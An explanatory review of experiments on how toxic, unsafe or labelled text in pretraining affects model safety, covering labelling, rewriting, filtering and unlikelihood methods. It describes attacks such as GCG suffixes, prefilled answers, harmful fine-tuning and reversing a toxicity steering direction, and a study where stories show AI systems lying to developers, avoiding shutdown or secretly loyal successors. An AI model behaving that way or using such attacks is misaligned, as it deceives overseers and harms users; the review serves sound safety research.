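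The last row therefore combines a change in the data with a change in how the model generates text, so the drop from 20.0% to about 8% isn't due to the tags alone. When the researchers introduced the tags only during instruction tuning, the rate after benign fine-tuning was about 30%. That is good evidence that a model better retains associations it learns in pretraining, an idea that other labelling methods also use.

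The figures measure how well safety training survived the mathematics fine-tuning, since all the models in the main comparison had an attack success rate (ASR) near zero beforehand. A company that kept its model's parameters private and never fine-tuned the model after safety training might see no difference between pretraining on raw web text and using the full set of interventions when users made direct harmful requests.

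### Why the safest pages may have done worse

The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% offers the most support of these results for keeping unsafe text. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe patterns doesn't learn how to respond to them. That is plausible, but the model did see harmful requests and refusals during instruction tuning. It lacked earlier exposure to the subjects of those requests.

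The filtered text lacked many other subjects too. A page with a passing reference to an election, a church or a glass of wine could score 1 or 2, so the filter probably removed plenty of ordinary history, news and fiction. The classifiers also leaned towards higher scores, which put many harmless pages above 0. The rise could therefore come from the narrower range of text rather than from the removal of harmful content in particular.

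The model trained on only the safest pages averaged 42.7% accuracy on standard benchmarks, compared with 42.8% for the raw-text model, so it wasn't weaker in general. But those benchmarks cover science questions, common sense, mathematics and trivia, and a model can do well on them while knowing little about fraud or extremism.

The gap between 38.8% and 43.8% could also be due to chance. To be significant at the 5% level, it would require about 740 prompts per model, assuming no variation between training runs. Benign fine-tuning could add more variation.

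The next row of the table shows that rewriting the mildly unsafe pages and putting them back lowered the ASR to 33.6%, which is lower than with the raw text. A model can evidently learn to resist harmful requests without seeing insults and threats in their original wording. The benefit may come from the subjects the pages cover, or simply from the many warnings in the rewritten versions. Either way, the result gives developers no reason to prefer the raw pages.

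A better control would be to remove an equal amount of harmless text on one subject, such as sport, and see whether the ASR rises as much. Trhlik and colleagues used a simpler control in their study of bias, and the comparison favoured filtering.

### Starting the treatment later

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up by several of the same researchers. They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, this time on 600 billion tokens. To test timing, they started each model on safe text only and added the rewritten pages and refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. They ran the series both with and without tagged unsafe text.

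With ordinary text generation, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe straight after pretraining. They completed the openings of harmful texts more often than the models trained on rewritten unsafe pages and refusals. The base models were safest when this treatment began after 20% or 60% of training. After benign fine-tuning, starting at around 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning of training was best both before and after this fine-tuning.

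The benefit did not extend to GCG attacks under ordinary generation, where the starting point made no noticeable difference. With SafeBeam, models resisted these attacks much better after starting at 20% or 60% than after starting at 0% or not at all.

A later start also means less treated text. The model that began at 20% had 480 billion tokens of training left, and the one that began at 60% had 240 billion. Sam and colleagues point out that safety didn't simply rise with the amount of treated text, since the models with start points in the middle often did best. That's a fair argument that timing has a separate effect, but it doesn't apply to the models trained only on safe text, which, unlike all the others, had no treated text.

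Missing knowledge may again be part of the reason. The model trained only on safe text correctly answered 6.0% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, while the model trained on treated text from the start answered 12.7%. But the model that began training on treated text 60% of the way through answered only 5.8% and was still among the safest base models, so factual knowledge can't be the main reason.

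Sam and colleagues also trained linear probes to tell safe from unsafe pages using the models' activations. The earlier the treatment began, the more cleanly the probes separated the two kinds of page, especially when the data included tags. As in the Harvard experiment, clean separation didn't guarantee the best behaviour. The models treated from the start weren't the safest base models under ordinary generation, but they did respond best to SafeBeam in most tests. This supports the idea that a model with a clear internal distinction between safe and unsafe text is easier to steer, though a simpler explanation is that these models had trained on the most tags and so predicted them most accurately.

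No model was trained on unsafe text in its original form without tags. The experiment therefore shows that including altered or tagged unsafe text is better than leaving it out, but not that toxic text itself is useful. It also can't show that training only on safe text is worse than ordinary pretraining, because it included no ordinarily pretrained model.

Sam and colleagues cite the Harvard paper as demonstrating that filtering can make models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The Harvard data are too weak to show this, because the 4chan model resisted attacks better only under strong steering, and by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

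### From removal to addition

A removal experiment can show that filtering harmed a model, but not that toxic text is the right remedy. If a filtered model has lost knowledge of extremism, a history of extremism might restore it as well as an extremist forum would. The experiments by Maini's and Sam's groups suggest that such substitutes can work better than the original toxic text, at least for helping models resist harmful requests. Neither group measured whether the substitutes also make it easier to steer a model away from insults.

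Extrapolation is also risky because the effect of toxic text may change direction as its share rises, as it did beyond 10% in the Harvard experiment. A study that compares only a natural level of toxicity with a lower one can't locate such a turning point. Steering the model that Longpre and colleagues trained with the inverse filter would be informative, because its training data had more than the natural share of toxic text but no text from a new source.

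Where that natural level lies also depends on the corpus. Longpre and colleagues worked with a version of C4 to which nobody had applied the obscenity blocklist, so their removal rates overstate how much toxic text was left in the standard version. Using the figure of 0.6% from Welbl and colleagues for standard C4, and assuming that 37% of 4chan text is toxic, the Harvard group's best mixture was about

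0.9 × 0.6% + 0.1 × 37% ≈ 4.2%

toxic. GPT-2's training corpus, which contained no deliberately added forum archive, was 4.3% toxic by the same threshold.

The match may be a coincidence. The GPT-2 and C4 figures count documents, while the estimate for the mixture assumes that toxic and harmless texts are about equally long. Scoring methods also differ. In the C4 version that Longpre's group used, 24% of documents scored above 0.5, and the blocklist can't fully explain the difference from the DeepMind figure. It removed 21% of the documents, so even if all of those had scored above 0.5, about 3.6% of the rest would too, which is six times the DeepMind figure.

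Still, the Harvard group may have done little more than restore the amount of toxicity that a lightly filtered web corpus already has. If so, their result would be evidence against strict filtering, and a developer with a lightly filtered corpus would not need to add 4chan data.

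## Experiments that keep toxic text but label or rewrite it

The models in the Harvard experiment were trained on unlabeled 4chan posts, where little except the occasional angry reply distinguished abuse from ordinary chat. Other researchers have kept toxic text in pretraining but labeled it as toxic. If most of the improvement in behavior comes from the labels, developers have good reason to label the toxic text already in a corpus but little reason to add more.

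To separate the effect of toxic text from the effect of labeling it, researchers would have to train four models, with and without toxic text and with and without labels, and then detoxify each one. No published study appears to have done all of this, but several have done part of it.

### A marker in front of every sentence

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared several ways of using toxicity scores during pretraining. The most successful was conditional training, which works as follows:

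1. Split each document into sentences and score every sentence with Detoxify, a toxicity classifier.
2. Put a "good" marker in front of each sentence that passes a chosen cut-off and a "bad" marker in front of each one that fails.
3. Pretrain on the marked text in the usual way.
4. When the model writes, start it off with the good marker.

An invented news item would look like this, with the markers in brackets:

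> (good) The council approved a new bus route on Tuesday. (bad) Only a moron would ride it. (good) The first buses run in May.

The researchers also prevented the model from writing either marker, according to the thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), which covers the same experiments.

The model still learns the insult, but as something that follows a bad marker. Bayes' rule shows what the good marker does. For any given preceding text,

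p(sentence | good) = p(sentence) × p(good | sentence) / p(good)

so the marker multiplies the ordinary probability of each sentence by the probability that the sentence would count as good. A model that predicted the markers perfectly would never write a bad sentence after a good marker. It would write just like a model trained to predict only the good sentences, with the bad ones left in place as context. In the ideal case, then, learning to write insults contributes nothing to the model's polite output. Any advantage must come from side effects, such as general knowledge picked up from the toxic sentences, or from seeing how a text continues after an insult.

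Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens from the Pile. Each model generated 4,096 texts without a prompt, and the researchers scored the texts' toxicity from 0 to 1 with Detoxify. The ordinary model averaged 0.0141 and the conditionally trained one 0.0011, 92% lower. The model trained on filtered data had the second-lowest average. Conditional training also slightly improved accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, while filtering lowered it.

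The researchers then had InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, write prompts designed to provoke offensive replies. Over ten rounds, it used the most successful prompts as examples for new ones. Conditional training and filtering both made the model much more resistant than ordinary training did, but every model's replies were still getting more toxic in the tenth round.

The comparison with filtering isn't quite even, because the filter discarded whole documents based on their average score, while the labels marked individual sentences. A long, polite article containing one slur would pass the filter, but the sentence with the slur would still be labeled. Some of the benefit of labels may therefore come from targeting individual sentences. A better control would have been a filter that removed only the toxic sentences, or kept them as context without training the model to predict them.

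The model trained with labels from the start ended up less toxic than models for which the researchers added labels only after half or 90% of the training data. Similarly, Maini and colleagues found that harmfulness tags protect a model better when they appear in pretraining than when they appear only in instruction tuning. But a model that gets labels late also gets fewer of them, so the effect of timing is hard to separate from the effect of quantity.

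### Labels help most when the prompt uses them

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) tested two kinds of label, one numerical and one written as an ordinary sentence. They split Nvidia's pretraining corpus into 2,000-token samples and scored each one's toxicity with Perspective. The numerical method, MEDA, puts "toxicity: 0.5" before toxic samples and "toxicity: 0.1" before the cleanest ones. The other method, INST, uses text such as "This is a toxic post. Post:" or its non-toxic equivalent.

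INST and MEDA labelled only samples with clearly high or low toxicity scores. Samples scoring 0.5 or more, 4.14% of the corpus, counted as toxic, and both methods labelled 90% of them. About a third of the samples scored below 0.1, and INST labelled 90% of these and MEDA half. Neither method labelled the samples in between, so most of the corpus had no label.

The researchers tested models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters on the full RealToxicityPrompts dataset, with the non-toxic label in front of each prompt. The table shows how much each method reduced the probability of at least one toxic continuation in 25, compared with ordinary pretraining.

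| Method | Reduction in toxicity probability |
|---|---|
| Replace toxic samples with non-toxic ones | 17% |
| MEDA | 54% |
| INST | 61% |

In a model with 8.3 billion parameters, filtering gave a 19.6% reduction and INST gave a 69.5% reduction, so the benefit didn't shrink as model size increased over this range.

Most of the gain disappeared when the prompt had no label. Prabhumoye and colleagues report that the label in the prompt accounted for 54 percentage points of the gain for INST and 43 for MEDA. If those figures use the same measure as the table, INST without its label lowered toxicity probability by only about 7% and MEDA by about 11%, both smaller reductions than filtering achieved.

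As the researchers acknowledge, anyone can also use the toxic label to ask for abuse by putting it in front of a prompt. This is a minor problem if a company controls the prompt, but a larger one if a developer publishes the model's parameters.

One result from Prabhumoye and colleagues goes against the idea that a model needs toxic text to recognize toxicity. On four tests of detecting offensive or biased language, each with 32 worked examples in the prompt, the filtered models did 2.5% better than ordinary ones on average, while MEDA and INST did 1.4% and 1.3% better. Longpre and colleagues had found that filtering made detection worse. The results may differ because Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced the toxic documents with new non-toxic samples. When they deleted the toxic documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8%.

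### Was the Harvard test of labels fair?

The Harvard model with 10% 4chan text and weak steering was less toxic than models trained with MEDA or INST labels. This could suggest that raw toxic text plus steering works better than labels, though the comparison probably understates how well labels work.

Li and colleagues apparently labelled only C4. Welbl and colleagues put the share of toxic documents in C4 at 0.6%, so only about 120 million of the 20 billion training tokens would have carried a toxic label, compared with about 7 billion in the smallest Nvidia training runs. A model can't learn much about a label that almost never appears in its training data. The 4chan model used for comparison was trained on about 2 billion tokens from the forum.

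The Harvard group also seems to have misapplied MEDA. They describe the method as attaching the actual Perspective score to each text, and they prompted the finished model with "toxicity: 0". Prabhumoye and colleagues used only the two fixed values, neither of which was zero. They had tried exact scores in one of their small models, where these lowered toxicity probability by just 7%, compared with 36% for the fixed values. If the Harvard group trained on exact scores, they tested a version that Prabhumoye and colleagues had already found to be much weaker.

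INST was tested more fairly, though still with very few toxic examples. The obvious next step would be to label the mixture that contains 10% 4chan text and steer the resulting model at the same strengths as the unlabelled one. If the labelled model did better, the forum posts would be best used with labels. Otherwise, the unlabelled model had probably already learned from the text what the labels would have added.

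### A verdict after every passage

The newest labelling method, Safety Reflection Pretraining, puts the label after the text instead of before it, so the model learns to judge the preceding text. Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University divide each document into passages of up to about 100 words and use a small classifier, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, to judge each one. After every passage they insert the label "Safe", or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. After an "Unsafe" label they add the signal that ends a text, so the model also learns to stop there.

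The Tsinghua group pretrained two 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages already filtered for quality and safety. It trained one on the plain pages and the other on the same pages with verdicts. The group then did supervised fine-tuning on both models with data that included safety examples, adding verdicts to the examples for the second model.

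Before that fine-tuning, the base model trained with verdicts completed 2.9% of a set of harmful openings in a harmful way, compared with 9.9% for the model trained without them. Both were trained on the same pages, so the difference must come from the verdicts and the stop signals attached to them, not from extra unsafe text.

The group also trained versions with labels in only one of the two stages, which shows how much the pretraining labels contribute to the finished model. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model complied with, as judged by another language model, when attackers either wrote the start of the answer for it or used the GCG search algorithm. DirectHarm4 and AdvBench are sets of harmful requests.

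| Stages with verdicts | Prefilled answer | GCG on DirectHarm4 | GCG on AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2% | 21.2% | 35.7% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% | 60.2% |
| Fine-tuning only | 17.7% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% | 1.6% |

Verdicts in pretraining did not help when the later fine-tuning examples lacked them, and on AdvBench they apparently did harm. The model had learned to check its own text but was then trained to answer without doing so. Verdicts in fine-tuning alone provided most of the protection. Against prefilled answers, they lowered the rate by 47 points, and adding verdicts to pretraining lowered it by another 10, more than half of what remained.

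In one example, an attacker asked the model how to break into a car and supplied the first words of an answer. The model continued with a muddled sentence about a wedge, flagged it as unsafe and stopped.

Pretraining with verdicts also made the model better at recognizing unsafe responses. The model that saw verdicts in both pretraining and fine-tuning caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model that saw them only in fine-tuning, although a slightly larger share of the responses it flagged were safe. More frequent verdicts gave better protection against attacks that used prefilled answers. In models with 360 million parameters, these attacks succeeded 21% of the time with a verdict every 100 words and 33% of the time with one every 1,000. General ability was nearly unchanged at 1.7 billion parameters, where the model pretrained with verdicts averaged 46.8% on six benchmarks,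 compared with 47.6% for the plain model.

The results after further fine-tuning depend on whether the developer controls it. The group assumed the developer could mix 30 of its own training examples into a customer's data and start every answer with the marker that opens a verdict. After fine-tuning on school mathematics, the model complied with none of the harmful requests with both measures in place and 20.8% without them. After fine-tuning on openly harmful answers, the rates were 7% and 79.5%. A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't impose either measure, so the method offers open models little defence against a determined attacker.

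### A small world with a definition of harm

With real text, it is difficult to tell whether a model copied an unsafe behaviour or worked it out. To separate the two, the Tsinghua group built MedSafetyWorld, a set of invented medical facts about which compounds cause safe outcomes, such as lower blood pressure, and which cause unsafe ones, such as heart failure.

The same fact can count as acceptable or harmful depending on the order in which a sentence presents it. Starting from a drug and naming its dangerous side effect counts as acceptable, since a patient might need to know it, but starting from heart failure and naming a drug that causes it counts as harmful, because it amounts to advice on poisoning someone.

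The group trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of such sentences, then taught them to answer questions and refuse harmful ones. They compared several versions of the pretraining data. For the results in the table, they fine-tuned the models only on safe questions and measured accuracy on legitimate questions.

| Pretraining data | Success of prefilled answers | Success after fine-tuning | Accuracy |
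|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sentences removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | – |
| Harmful sentences rewritten as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | – |
| All mentions of unsafe outcomes removed | near 0 | near 0 | 53.9% |
| Harmful sentences removed, verdicts added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

The first row shows that a model can produce harmful answers without having read any. The model had learned that a certain drug causes heart failure, and when asked, it could work backward from the effect to the drug. Removing side effects from the training data as well stopped the harmful answers, but accuracy fell from 73.5% to 53.9% because the model no longer knew much of what a legitimate user would ask about.

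Rewriting did worse than removal on both attacks. The rewritten sentences describe the outcome as dangerous, but if they still connect it to the drug, the model can learn the harmful fact along with the warning. A warning can discourage a tone or a habit, but it doesn't remove the fact from what the model learns. That could explain why rewriting failed here but helped in Maini and colleagues' experiments, where the model was also trained on many examples of people declining harmful requests.

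The model in the last row trained on the same sentences as the model in the first row, with verdicts added. The group had removed all harmful instructions from those sentences, so the model's resistance came from the verdicts and did not require harmful text. Adding verdicts only in later fine-tuning was much less effective. An attacker who began the answer with a forged "Safe" verdict then succeeded 44.2% of the time instead of 7.6%.

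The most relevant comparison for the 4chan claim would be with the group's baseline model, which was trained on all the sentences, including the harmful ones, without labels. The researchers plot its result as a point on a chart but give no figures for it in their discussion. The figures they do discuss show that labels can make filtered data safer, but not whether the filtered model resisted attacks better or worse than an unfiltered one. Even a clear answer would concern dangerous knowledge, not the rudeness that the Harvard group measured.

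### Asking for rudeness during training

A fine-tuning method resembles the 4chan idea, because it trains a model on toxic replies to get polite ones. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) adds an instruction requesting the unwanted behaviour to each training prompt, and leaves it out at test time. Because the instruction already accounts for the toxic reply, training is less likely to make the model toxic by default.

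The researchers took posts and replies from Change My View, a Reddit forum where users argue about each other's opinions, and kept only replies that were both persuasive and toxic. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2 base model on about 24,000 posts, each paired with one of these replies. In the inoculated versions, each prompt asked for a mean or harassing response. They scored the fine-tuned models' replies with OpenAI's moderation tool.

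Four of the five instructions tested made the model less toxic than one trained on the same replies without any instruction and asked to behave well during testing. The blunter wordings worked best. An instruction to write "a very mean and disrespectful response" helped more than one to write a harassing response, and an instruction to trigger a moderation system didn't help. Irrelevant instructions, such as one to answer in English, worked less well than the successful ones, so the benefit depended on naming the behaviour.

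The replies also became slightly more persuasive, perhaps because the language model that judged them was biased toward polite arguments. But applying the method to clean data, by placing requests for harassment before harmless Reddit replies, made the trained model worse at following instructions, presumably because the replies contradicted the requests.

Of the experiments with labels, this one most clearly shows a model trained on toxic text being less toxic because of how the text was presented. Unlike INST, the method needs no label at test time. But Wichers and colleagues started from a pretrained model that had already learned the meaning of words such as "disrespectful". A model at the start of pretraining hasn't, so the result may not carry over. The result also doesn't support adding toxic replies, since the aim was to limit the harm from data that a developer wanted for another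 reason, in this case its persuasiveness.

### Rewriting the toxic parts

If labels matter because they keep the model from imitating toxic text, removing the toxicity and keeping the rest might work just as well. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Detoxification for LLM*, using a language model to rewrite toxic passages while preserving their meaning.

An instruction to rewrite politely isn't always enough, so they also train a small model on hate speech. At each step of the rewriting, they compare the two models' predictions and make the words that the hate-speech model favours less likely. The more the two models disagree, the more words they suppress and the more strongly. They produce several versions of each text and keep the one with the highest value of

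score = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ) × similarity to the original

where λ sets the balance between politeness and faithfulness.

Shao and colleagues rewrote a collection of hateful statements and fine-tuned existing models on the result. They report that the probability of GPT2-XL producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.42 to 0.18. For three models of about 7 billion parameters, they report that their method had the best results of those they compared.

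None of these models was pretrained on rewritten text. Their pretraining data included whatever toxic material the original developers had left in, and the rewritten text was used afterwards to detoxify them. The researchers then measured toxicity without another round of post-training. They used Detoxify both to choose the rewritten texts and to score the final models, which favours their method if the classifier misses some kinds of toxicity. The experiment shows that polite paraphrases can make a model less toxic, but it can't show how a model pretrained only on paraphrases would respond to steering or DPO.

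### Training against toxic words

A developer can also use toxic text as an example of what not to write. Korbak and colleagues tried a simple version called unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the words in toxic sentences. Models trained this way resisted their hostile prompts better than models trained with any other method they tested, including conditional training, but scored very poorly on the LAMBADA benchmark.

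Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, apply the penalty more selectively. They use influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the weight given to one piece of training data would alter a model's output. For every token in the training text, they calculate how much it promotes known toxic continuations and subtract how much it promotes harmless ones. This keeps common words such as "the" off the list. They select at most 2% of tokens, including the immediate neighbours of the worst ones, and train with

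loss = −Σ ln p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ ln p(selected tokens)

so the model improves its score by predicting the ordinary tokens and by failing to predict the selected ones.

Unlike most studies of pretraining data, this one includes a test after DPO. The researchers trained each model on 1 billion tokens of web text, repeated four times. The filter replaced toxic documents with clean ones. The table shows the probability that a prompt from RealToxicityPrompts led to at least one toxic continuation out of 25.

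| Model | Ordinary | Filtered | Ordinary, then DPO | IF-Guide | IF-Guide, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 0.560 | 0.304 | 0.330 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.575 | 0.334 | 0.403 | 0.085 | 0.070 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.591 | 0.357 | 0.433 | 0.065 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.593 | 0.350 | 0.478 | 0.085 | 0.092 |

In all four models, filtering alone led to less toxic output than ordinary pretraining followed by DPO. In the Harvard experiment, by contrast, the model trained with extra toxic text was less toxic than the clean one after DPO. The two studies used different preference data, and this one did not add a forum archive to either version of its web text.

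The models trained with IF-Guide were still much less toxic than the ordinary models after DPO, although DPO helped them less in proportion. It removed 41% of the ordinary Pythia-160M's toxicity and 35% of the IF-Guide version's. For Pythia-1B, the figures were 27% and 26%, and in Llama-3.2-1B, DPO slightly increased the IF-Guide version's toxicity. This is weak evidence that a model which has learned less toxic behaviour is harder to improve further, as the crowding theory predicts, but the effect is tiny compared with the advantage the IF-Guide models had before DPO.

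IF-Guide also harmed Pythia-1B's language modeling more than DPO did. It raised perplexity from 18.7 to 22.2, equivalent to a 0.17 rise in loss, and lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 50.9% to 46.4%. DPO raised perplexity only to 19.1 and improved LAMBADA accuracy. Coalson and colleagues attribute the harm to the small amount of training data and expect it to shrink in real use, but they lacked the resources to test this.

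They did find a way to apply the method with less compute. Fine-tuning an ordinary model with the same penalty reduced toxicity about as much, and raised perplexity by no more than 6.5%. Fine-tuning also worked on Pythia-12B, which had already been trained on 300 billion tokens of ordinary text. Korbak and colleagues had found that starting late worked clearly worse, so the advantage of starting early seems to depend on the method.

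The penalty also made the model harder to attack. GCG, which searches for prompt endings that make a model write a particular toxic text, succeeded on about 40% of 100 prompts against the ordinary and DPO versions of Pythia-410M, and on 22% of them against the IF-Guide version. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Coalson and colleagues explain this by saying their models never form toxic representations. At intermediate layers, the IF-Guide version of Pythia-1B gave toxic words an average probability of at most 0.004. In the DPO version, toxic words became likely at around the tenth layer, and only the last three layers made them slightly less likely. But a steering test complicates that explanation. The researchers computed a toxicity direction for each model and added it to the last layer's activations at different strengths. In the IF-Guide model, steering one way changed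 nothing, while steering the other way made every prompt produce a toxic continuation. The model had kept a direction that suppressed toxicity, and anyone with access to its activations could reverse it.

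## Does the effect extend to other kinds of unwanted text?

The Harvard experiment tested only one kind of unwanted text, abusive posts from 4chan. Developers also worry about text that might teach a model to deceive people or to help someone make a weapon. Stories about misbehaving AI systems have produced a reversal much like the 4chan model's, but only when they were spread throughout pretraining. The evidence favours removing text that contains dangerous knowledge.

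### Stories about AI systems that misbehave

The closest parallel to the 4chan result comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, a paper by the research group Geodesic Research and its co-authors. They tested whether models come to behave like the AI systems they read about. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on another 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality documents, a stage called midtraining. Stories and articles about misaligned AI made up about 1% of one model's training text. Misaligned AI systems act against their developers' intentions, for example by lying to them or avoiding shutdown.

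Other language models wrote these documents, which ranged from news reports to film plots. Nearly 2,800 documents were based on each of 2,671 test scenarios. In each scenario, the model being tested chooses between two actions. For example, an AI designing its own successor can make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Another 1,503 scenarios had no matching documents, so they show whether the effect extends beyond the situations the documents cover.

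All the models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations followed by DPO on about 260,000 pairs of answers. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training.

| Pretraining data | Matched scenarios: base | Matched scenarios: after post-training | Held-out scenarios: base | Held-out scenarios: after post-training |
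|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 39.6% | 29.2% |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9% | 30.8% | 21.7% | 24.6% |
| Misalignment stories throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 40.1% | 19.0% |
| Misalignment stories in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 59.8% | 37.9% |
| Misalignment stories in an extra final 1% | 73.5% | 45.7% | 67.9% | 39.0% |
| Positive stories throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 5.9% | 9.6% |

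As with 4chan text, the model trained on misalignment stories throughout started out worse than the ordinary model but ended up better. A system prompt with instructions to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant increased that model's advantage, with rates of 20.9% and 33.5% on the matched scenarios.

The held-out scenarios make the better comparison because both base models started at about 40% on them. A model that starts with a higher rate has more room to drop, which could exaggerate the benefit of post-training. Even from the same starting rate, the two models were 10 points apart after post-training.

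The researchers suggest that this may be the effect Li and colleagues described, in which pretraining a model on text about an unwanted behaviour makes that behaviour easier to target in post-training.

### How close the parallel is

The safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxicity and requests for dangerous help, not deception or the pursuit of power. The misalignment model's rate had also begun to fall before post-training, so lowering it didn't require training against misalignment. It dropped substantially in the first 8.4 billion tokens of midtraining, although the share of misalignment stories stayed the same. The researchers didn't expect this drop and found no obvious error in their set-up that would explain it.

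This may be because the misalignment stories also explained why the AI had rejected the better option. The training data therefore described both choices many times, and post-training may only have had to change which one the model tended to choose. Training a model on neutral descriptions of the same dilemmas would show whether the bad behaviour mattered. The experiment didn't include this comparison, and the Harvard experiment similarly didn't test text from a polite forum.

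The timing of the stories is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to add bad text on purpose. Adding stories only in midtraining, or in a short extra stage after it, left the finished model about 10 points worse than the ordinary one. Those late additions came to roughly 500 million tokens, a tenth of the amount given to the model trained on stories throughout. Post-training lowered these models' misalignment rates by 23 and 28 points on the matched scenarios, compared with 10 for the ordinary model. Their misalignment was in a sense easier to reduce, but it started so much higher that they still finished worse.

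The other weaknesses concern measurement. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train, so the researchers could do only one run per mixture. Their error bars therefore cover variation in prompt wording but not between training runs. The models were also tested on choosing between two printed options, which is very different from deceiving someone during a task.

The ordinary model also had the strongest tendency to choose an option because of its position. Every question appeared in both orders, so a model that always picked the first option would score 50%, and a weaker position bias moves the score toward 50%. If the misalignment model had no position bias, the ordinary model would have to choose about a third of its answers by position to explain the whole gap between them. The researchers describe the bias in their models as small, so it probably explains only part of the gap.

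The filtered model offers mixed support for the idea that a model has to know a behaviour before training can remove it. Post-training left its rate of misaligned actions unchanged on the matched scenarios and raised it by 3 points on the others, but the rate was still lower than the ordinary model's on both sets. Filtering was therefore the better choice for a developer who isn't going to add anything. The filter removed far more than hostile text, because it was meant to exclude almost all discussion of AI, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data.

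Positive stories did much better than either filtering or misalignment stories, and they worked even without the web's existing discussion of misbehaving AI. With AI text filtered out and positive stories added, the finished model's rate on the matched scenarios was 15.6%, close to the 13.2% for positive stories added to ordinary text. But the positive stories often described an AI that considered a misaligned action and turned it down, so the model was still exposed to the bad behaviour along with a judgement on it, much as it is with labelled toxic text.

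### Removing dangerous knowledge

The ordinary model in that experiment came from an earlier study of a different kind of unwanted text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. This matters most for models whose parameters are public.

The researchers filtered the training data in two steps:

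1. A list of technical terms picked out any document that contained at least two of them. This flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones were really about the dangerous topics.

The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed everything the list had flagged. Other text replaced what each version removed, so all the models trained on 550 billion tokens. The two-step filter used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

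The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as virus engineering. The questions are harmless, but they cover knowledge related to dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for chance, so the researchers removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version, in which the model had to assign a high probability to the right answer without seeing the alternatives. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and they showed no clear loss of general ability.

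The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of text about the removed topics. The filtered models resisted this attack for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. One of those methods, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its activations when it processes dangerous text. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it didn't give the filtered models any of the missing knowledge.

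Maini and colleagues saw the opposite with requests for harmful help, where training on only the safest pages left models slightly easier to corrupt through harmless fine-tuning. The difference makes sense because fine-tuning on unrelated text can remove a habit of refusing but can't supply facts about viruses.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and mixed the results into the last stage of pretraining. The false documents gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, although confidently wrong beliefs might have been expected to work better than the ignorance that filtering creates. The documents often raised the filtered models' test scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the vocabulary.

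When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models still used it about as readily as the unfiltered model did. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complement each other, though none of the defences held up against fine-tuning combined with supplied text. The researchers didn't train any of these models to follow instructions, so the study shows that a model can be kept ignorant, but not whether such a model can learn to decline requests.

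### Refusing what the model never learned

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested exactly that. Their models were too small to know anything truly dangerous, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and compared three filters:

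- Document filtering drops whole pages that a classifier judges to be medical.
- Token masking leaves the medical words on the page, but the model isn't trained to predict them.
- Token removal also replaces those words with a marker, so the model never reads them.

Token removal reduced medical ability the most, and its advantage grew with model size. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained on unfiltered data needed 1/7,000 as much computing power to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 as much to match the one trained with document filtering. All the filtered models of that size scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

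The researchers then fine-tuned these models to refuse common health questions in one sentence and to answer ordinary questions normally. They repeated the fine-tuning with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions of both kinds.

The token-removal model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. This goes against the idea that a model must know a subject to learn to refuse questions about it, which predicts that the filtered models would do worse. The token-masking model refused slightly fewer health questions than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model did badly because it refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

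Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the model only has to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. After token removal, the model has hardly ever processed the word "catheter", so a question about catheters is easy to spot. The results for the other filters fit this account. Token masking lets the model process medical words as context, so they're less unfamiliar. Document filtering leaves in medical words that appear on the pages it keeps, so the difference between familiar and unfamiliar words is less clear.

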